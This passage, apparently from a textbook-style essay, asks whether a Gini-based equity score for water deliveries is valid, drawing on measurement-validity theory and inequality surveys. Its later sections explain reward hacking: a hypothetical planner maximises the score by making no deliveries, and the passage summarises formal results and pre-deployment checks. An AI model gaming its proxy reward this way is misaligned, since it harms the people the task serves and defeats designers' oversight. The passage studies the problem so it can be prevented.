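| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Changes in the score when only people's habits change |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that aren't in the formula? | More complaints, or more people fetching water elsewhere, when scores are low |
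| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already have reason to believe? | Lower scores where one village has much worse roads |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A trial period that also tracks how operators change their behaviour |

A score can be unreliable even if its formula always gives the same number for the same stocks. Suppose both villages start the day with 20 litres per person, and the truck adds 20 litres per person to A's tank in the morning and the same to B's in the afternoon. The score is 0.83 at noon and 1.00 in the evening. If nobody considers the gap at noon inequitable, the difference between the scores reflects only when someone read the gauges. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar fault in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages a person received within a rolling month. Someone paid on 30 March and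 again on 29 April could appear to earn twice her real monthly wage and lose benefits as a result.

The score 1 − G has good face validity for most two-village states, but poor face validity when it gives a near-perfect score to a state in which the smallest village has no water. Its content validity is limited because it leaves out need, past shares and whether anyone consulted the villagers. The designer can correct some of these problems by changing the inputs.

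Discriminant validity is harder to check by looking at the formula. Some American health programmes offer extra care to the patients who need it most, and use predicted costs to identify them. According to Jacobs and Wallach, Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The stock in a tank likewise depends on both how much the truck delivered and how much people used. If both villages receive the same deliveries but B waters its gardens, B's stock falls and so does the score. A planner would respond by sending B more water. Whether that is equitable depends on whether gardens count as a need, but 1 − G is the same whether the water was used in a garden or a clinic.

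Agreement between measures of the same value, known as convergent validity, may prove little if the measures rely on the same data. The Gini and Atkinson indices will usually rise and fall together if both use the same stocks, and both will leave out the clinic. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If all the models use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, they will tend to agree, which will hide the fact that police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.

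How to repair a measure depends on how it fails. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that an unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea that needs better proxies, while an invalid one may measure something else well. Faulty gauges should be replaced. If the problem is that 1 − G ignores need, better gauges won't help, but the index may still be a good measure of how evenly the villages' reserves are spread. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies the same checklist to a numerical measure of gender bias in search rankings, using both arguments and experiments, so a single number can be audited this way.

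### Do people accept the principles behind the Gini index?

Economists often justify an index by the principles it satisfies. That would be indirect evidence of validity if people accepted the principles. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell used a questionnaire to test whether they do, and concluded in *Measurement of Income Inequality* (1992) that the transfer principle is not universally accepted. According to Jancewicz's *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, the respondents were 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany who had some training in economics but hadn't taken a course that covered measuring inequality.

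In one question, the students were asked which of two lists of incomes was more unequal, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list is the first after the person with 7 gives 1 to the person with 4, which lowers the Gini index from 0.34 to 0.33. Only 35% of the students said the second list was less unequal, while 42% said it was more unequal and 22% saw no difference. When another question described in words a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, 60% agreed that it reduces inequality.

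Jancewicz repeated the survey with about 130 Polish students and got similar results, 38% with numbers and 55% with words. She then interviewed some of the students who had given puzzling answers. Several said the first list was evenly spaced, and the change broke the pattern and left the poorest person further behind. Most hadn't noticed a transfer. When they read the principle in words, they pictured a rich person giving to a poor one. Once they saw the conflict, they reluctantly gave up the principle or changed their answer about the lists.

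Students may not be typical, so *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,028 people in France. Each participant compared 40 pairs of five-person income lists that differed by a transfer of one unit. Participants said the transfer reduced inequality in 38% of cases and increased it in 20%, and they were neutral in the other 42%.

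Some of them evidently misunderstood the task or didn't try. Four more pairs tested attention by including a list in which everyone had the same amount, and only 448 participants correctly identified that list as less unequal all four times. In this group, acceptance of transfers rose to 52%. Participants accepted 67% of transfers from the richest person to the poorest, but fewer than 40% of transfers that involved neither of these people.

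Support was no stronger for scale invariance, the principle that multiplying all incomes by the same number leaves inequality unchanged. In the 1992 survey, 37% of students answered both numerical questions as the principle requires, and 47% agreed with it when it was stated in words. *Risk and Inequality Perceptions* (Amiel and Cowell, 2001) reports a later experiment in which 236 students compared areas of an imaginary country. Each area was shown with two incomes, and half its people had the lower one and half the higher. The national average income was 1,000, and basic needs cost 400.

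| Incomes in the poorer and richer area | Poorer area more unequal | Equally unequal | Richer area more unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 400 and 400, 800 | 40% | 28% | 29% |
| 600, 900 and 900, 1,350 | 24% | 22% | 53% |
| 1,200, 1,800 and 1,800, 2,700 | 16% | 24% | 59% |

The Gini index is the same for both areas in every row, but at most 28% of the students said the two areas were equally unequal. Their answers changed with the level of income. In the first row, half the people in the poorer area can't afford basic needs, and this was the only row where more students called the poorer area the more unequal one. In a separate question, 32% said raising all incomes by the same proportion leaves inequality unchanged, and 41% said it depends on the income levels.

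These answers may mean that the students confused inequality with poverty, or that they use "inequality" to include something the Gini index leaves out. The second possibility matters more for a score of equity in water distribution. A villager who thinks that a split of 2 and 4 litres is less equitable than a split of 200 and 400 has a good reason, whether or not an economist would call the difference inequality.

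The surveys don't refute either principle. Their questions were about income inequality, so villagers might answer differently about water equity, and the interviews show that people revise their answers when they think again. But a designer can't claim that 1 − G matches what people mean just because it follows from principles that everybody accepts. The evidence for 1 − G is strongest when a plan moves water from the best-supplied village to the worst-supplied one, and much weaker when two plans differ only in how they treat the villages in between.

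### Why a good score can fail under a planner

Even if villagers' judgements agree with a score on every state anyone has seen, a planner may find states that nobody has seen. For example, suppose both villages start the day with 10 litres per person, and the truck can make up to three trips, each adding 20 litres per person to one tank. Human dispatchers have always made all three trips. Suppose also that the villagers care about the stock in the poorer village.

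| Trips | Stocks | 1 − G | Stock in the poorer village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to one village | 70 / 10 | 0.63 | 10 |
| Two to one village, one to the other | 50 / 30 | 0.88 | 30 |
| One to each village | 30 / 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| None | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 10 |

The dispatchers' records contain only the first two outcomes, which both measures rank the same way, so a check against these records would show perfect agreement. But a planner that maximises 1 − G will never choose 50 / 30, and if fuel has any cost, it will leave the truck in the garage.

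This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a program does well by the measure it optimises and badly by the one its designer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy, the reward the agent actually optimises. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

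J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy is safe in this sense only if raising it can never lower the true total. Here, making no trips has a higher proxy score but a lower true score than making three trips, split two and one, so the pair of scores is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose its policy.

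1. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and the worst policy. The agent can follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both expected totals rise steadily.
2. Any other policy π therefore ties with one of these mixtures under the proxy and with one under the true reward. Say the proxy puts it level with λ = 0.4 and the true reward with λ = 0.6.
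3. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then beats π according to the proxy and loses to it according to the true reward, so the pair is hackable.
4. To avoid this, both rewards must give the same λ for every policy, which means that they rank all policies identically.

A longer proof covers agents that can't coordinate their choices with a single toss. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies, so restricting the agent to those doesn't help. It applies to discounted sums of Markov rewards, which include the discounted sum of state scores. The proof doesn't cover scoring a plan by its worst state, but the truck example shows that this wouldn't prevent the problem.

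An imperfect score can more often be safe when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of them is safe, because no choice that scores higher is actually worse. Rewarding it for only one room isn't safe, because cleaning that room alone scores higher than cleaning the other two. They concluded that a finite list always allows some imperfect but safe proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which fails, for example, when there are only two policies and one is truly better. Any proxy that distinguishes them then either matches the true ranking completely or reverses it.

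The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility result to errors in the model an agent uses to predict what will happen. For these errors, even the guarantee for finite lists no longer holds. For instance, if the model underestimates how much B's tank leaks, plans that store water there will score too high, even if the formula for equity is perfect.

A hackable score won't necessarily lead to a bad plan. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts excellent policies with low scores, which a planner is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, it counts optimisation as hacking only when the resulting policy does worse than that behaviour by the true reward. If dispatchers normally achieve 50 / 30, a planner that makes no trips is hacking the score,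 and one that makes a trip to each village is not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method rules out hacking in this weaker sense. That would give villagers a useful guarantee that the planner is no worse than their dispatchers, but it could still be inequitable.

Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers deliberately built flawed rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rises along with the proxy for a while and then collapses. A planner that improves equity in its early trials could therefore still fail after further training.

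### Checks before a planner goes to work

A random sample of plans is a poor test of a score, because a planner doesn't choose at random. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the score. A random sample of 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including it, but if it has the highest score, a planner that searches all 10,000 will choose it every time. The designer should therefore examine the plans with the highest scores. In the truck example, checking what the top two plans do to each village would show that one of them delivers no water.

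Running the planner again with another index can reveal a flaw that nobody was looking for. Nash welfare, the product of the stocks, is 700, 1,500, 900 and 100 for the four outcomes in the table, so 50 / 30 scores highest. This disagrees with 1 − G, so the choice of plan depends on the formula. The Atkinson index would have been falsely reassuring, because it also treats 10 / 10 as perfectly equal. A second index is useful only if it rests on different assumptions, and ideally it also uses different data, such as deliveries instead of stocks.

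The designer also has to ask the people affected. The inequality surveys show that people can answer very differently when a question uses numbers instead of words, so it makes sense to use both and to explain what the numbers mean for a household's day. Jancewicz found that some students answered "the same" when they meant "I don't know", and that many contradictions disappeared when people ranked three lists together instead of comparing them in pairs. As with ValuePlanner, the questions should include close calls and ask how large the differences are. They should also cover the plans the planner scores highest.

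The designer should use some of people's answers to these questions to adjust the formula and keep the rest to test the final version. The designer also has to repeat the checks when conditions change, because a new road or a longer drought gives the planner new options. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

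### Who decides what equity means?

When villagers disagree about what is equitable, more data won't show whose view should count. Jancewicz notes that economists originally defined inequality, but that policymakers also have a claim to define it because they act on the figures. Citizens have a claim too, according to Jancewicz, because policymakers care about inequality mainly on their behalf.

Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how to measure it once its meaning is agreed. Their main example is COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company that made it replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't meet both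 standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this was a disagreement about values, and that debating it in mathematical terms hid the choice from the people it affected most.

Under this division, engineers can decide how often to read the gauges, but they have no special authority to decide whether a clinic's needs count, or how many people's comfort could justify leaving someone else without water.

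If a majority vote settled these questions, the inhabitants of the neglected village, who are about 1% of the population, would lose whenever the others put themselves first. Fitting the score to the typical opinion isn't much safer, because a formula can match the median opinion even when few people agree with it. Aymeric and Magdalou estimated how much weight each of their 448 attentive participants gave to each position in the income ranking. The median weights were close to those of the Gini index, but only 10% to 36% of individuals, depending on the method of estimation, had weights that fit the transfer principle.

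A water authority could run the planner once under each meaning of fairness that villagers seriously defend, which could leave it fewer questions to settle. If every run produces the same delivery plan, the authority can send the truck before the disagreement is resolved. Where the plans differ, it can publish them in litres per household, so that people can debate them without knowing what a Gini index is. The final decision should lie with a body that the villagers can hold to account, within limits that a majority can't vote away, such as a legal minimum supply. Villagers also need a way to reopen the decision, because the demands of different groups can change after the planner has started work. McKinlay and colleagues include balancing such conflicting demands in their definition of value alignment.
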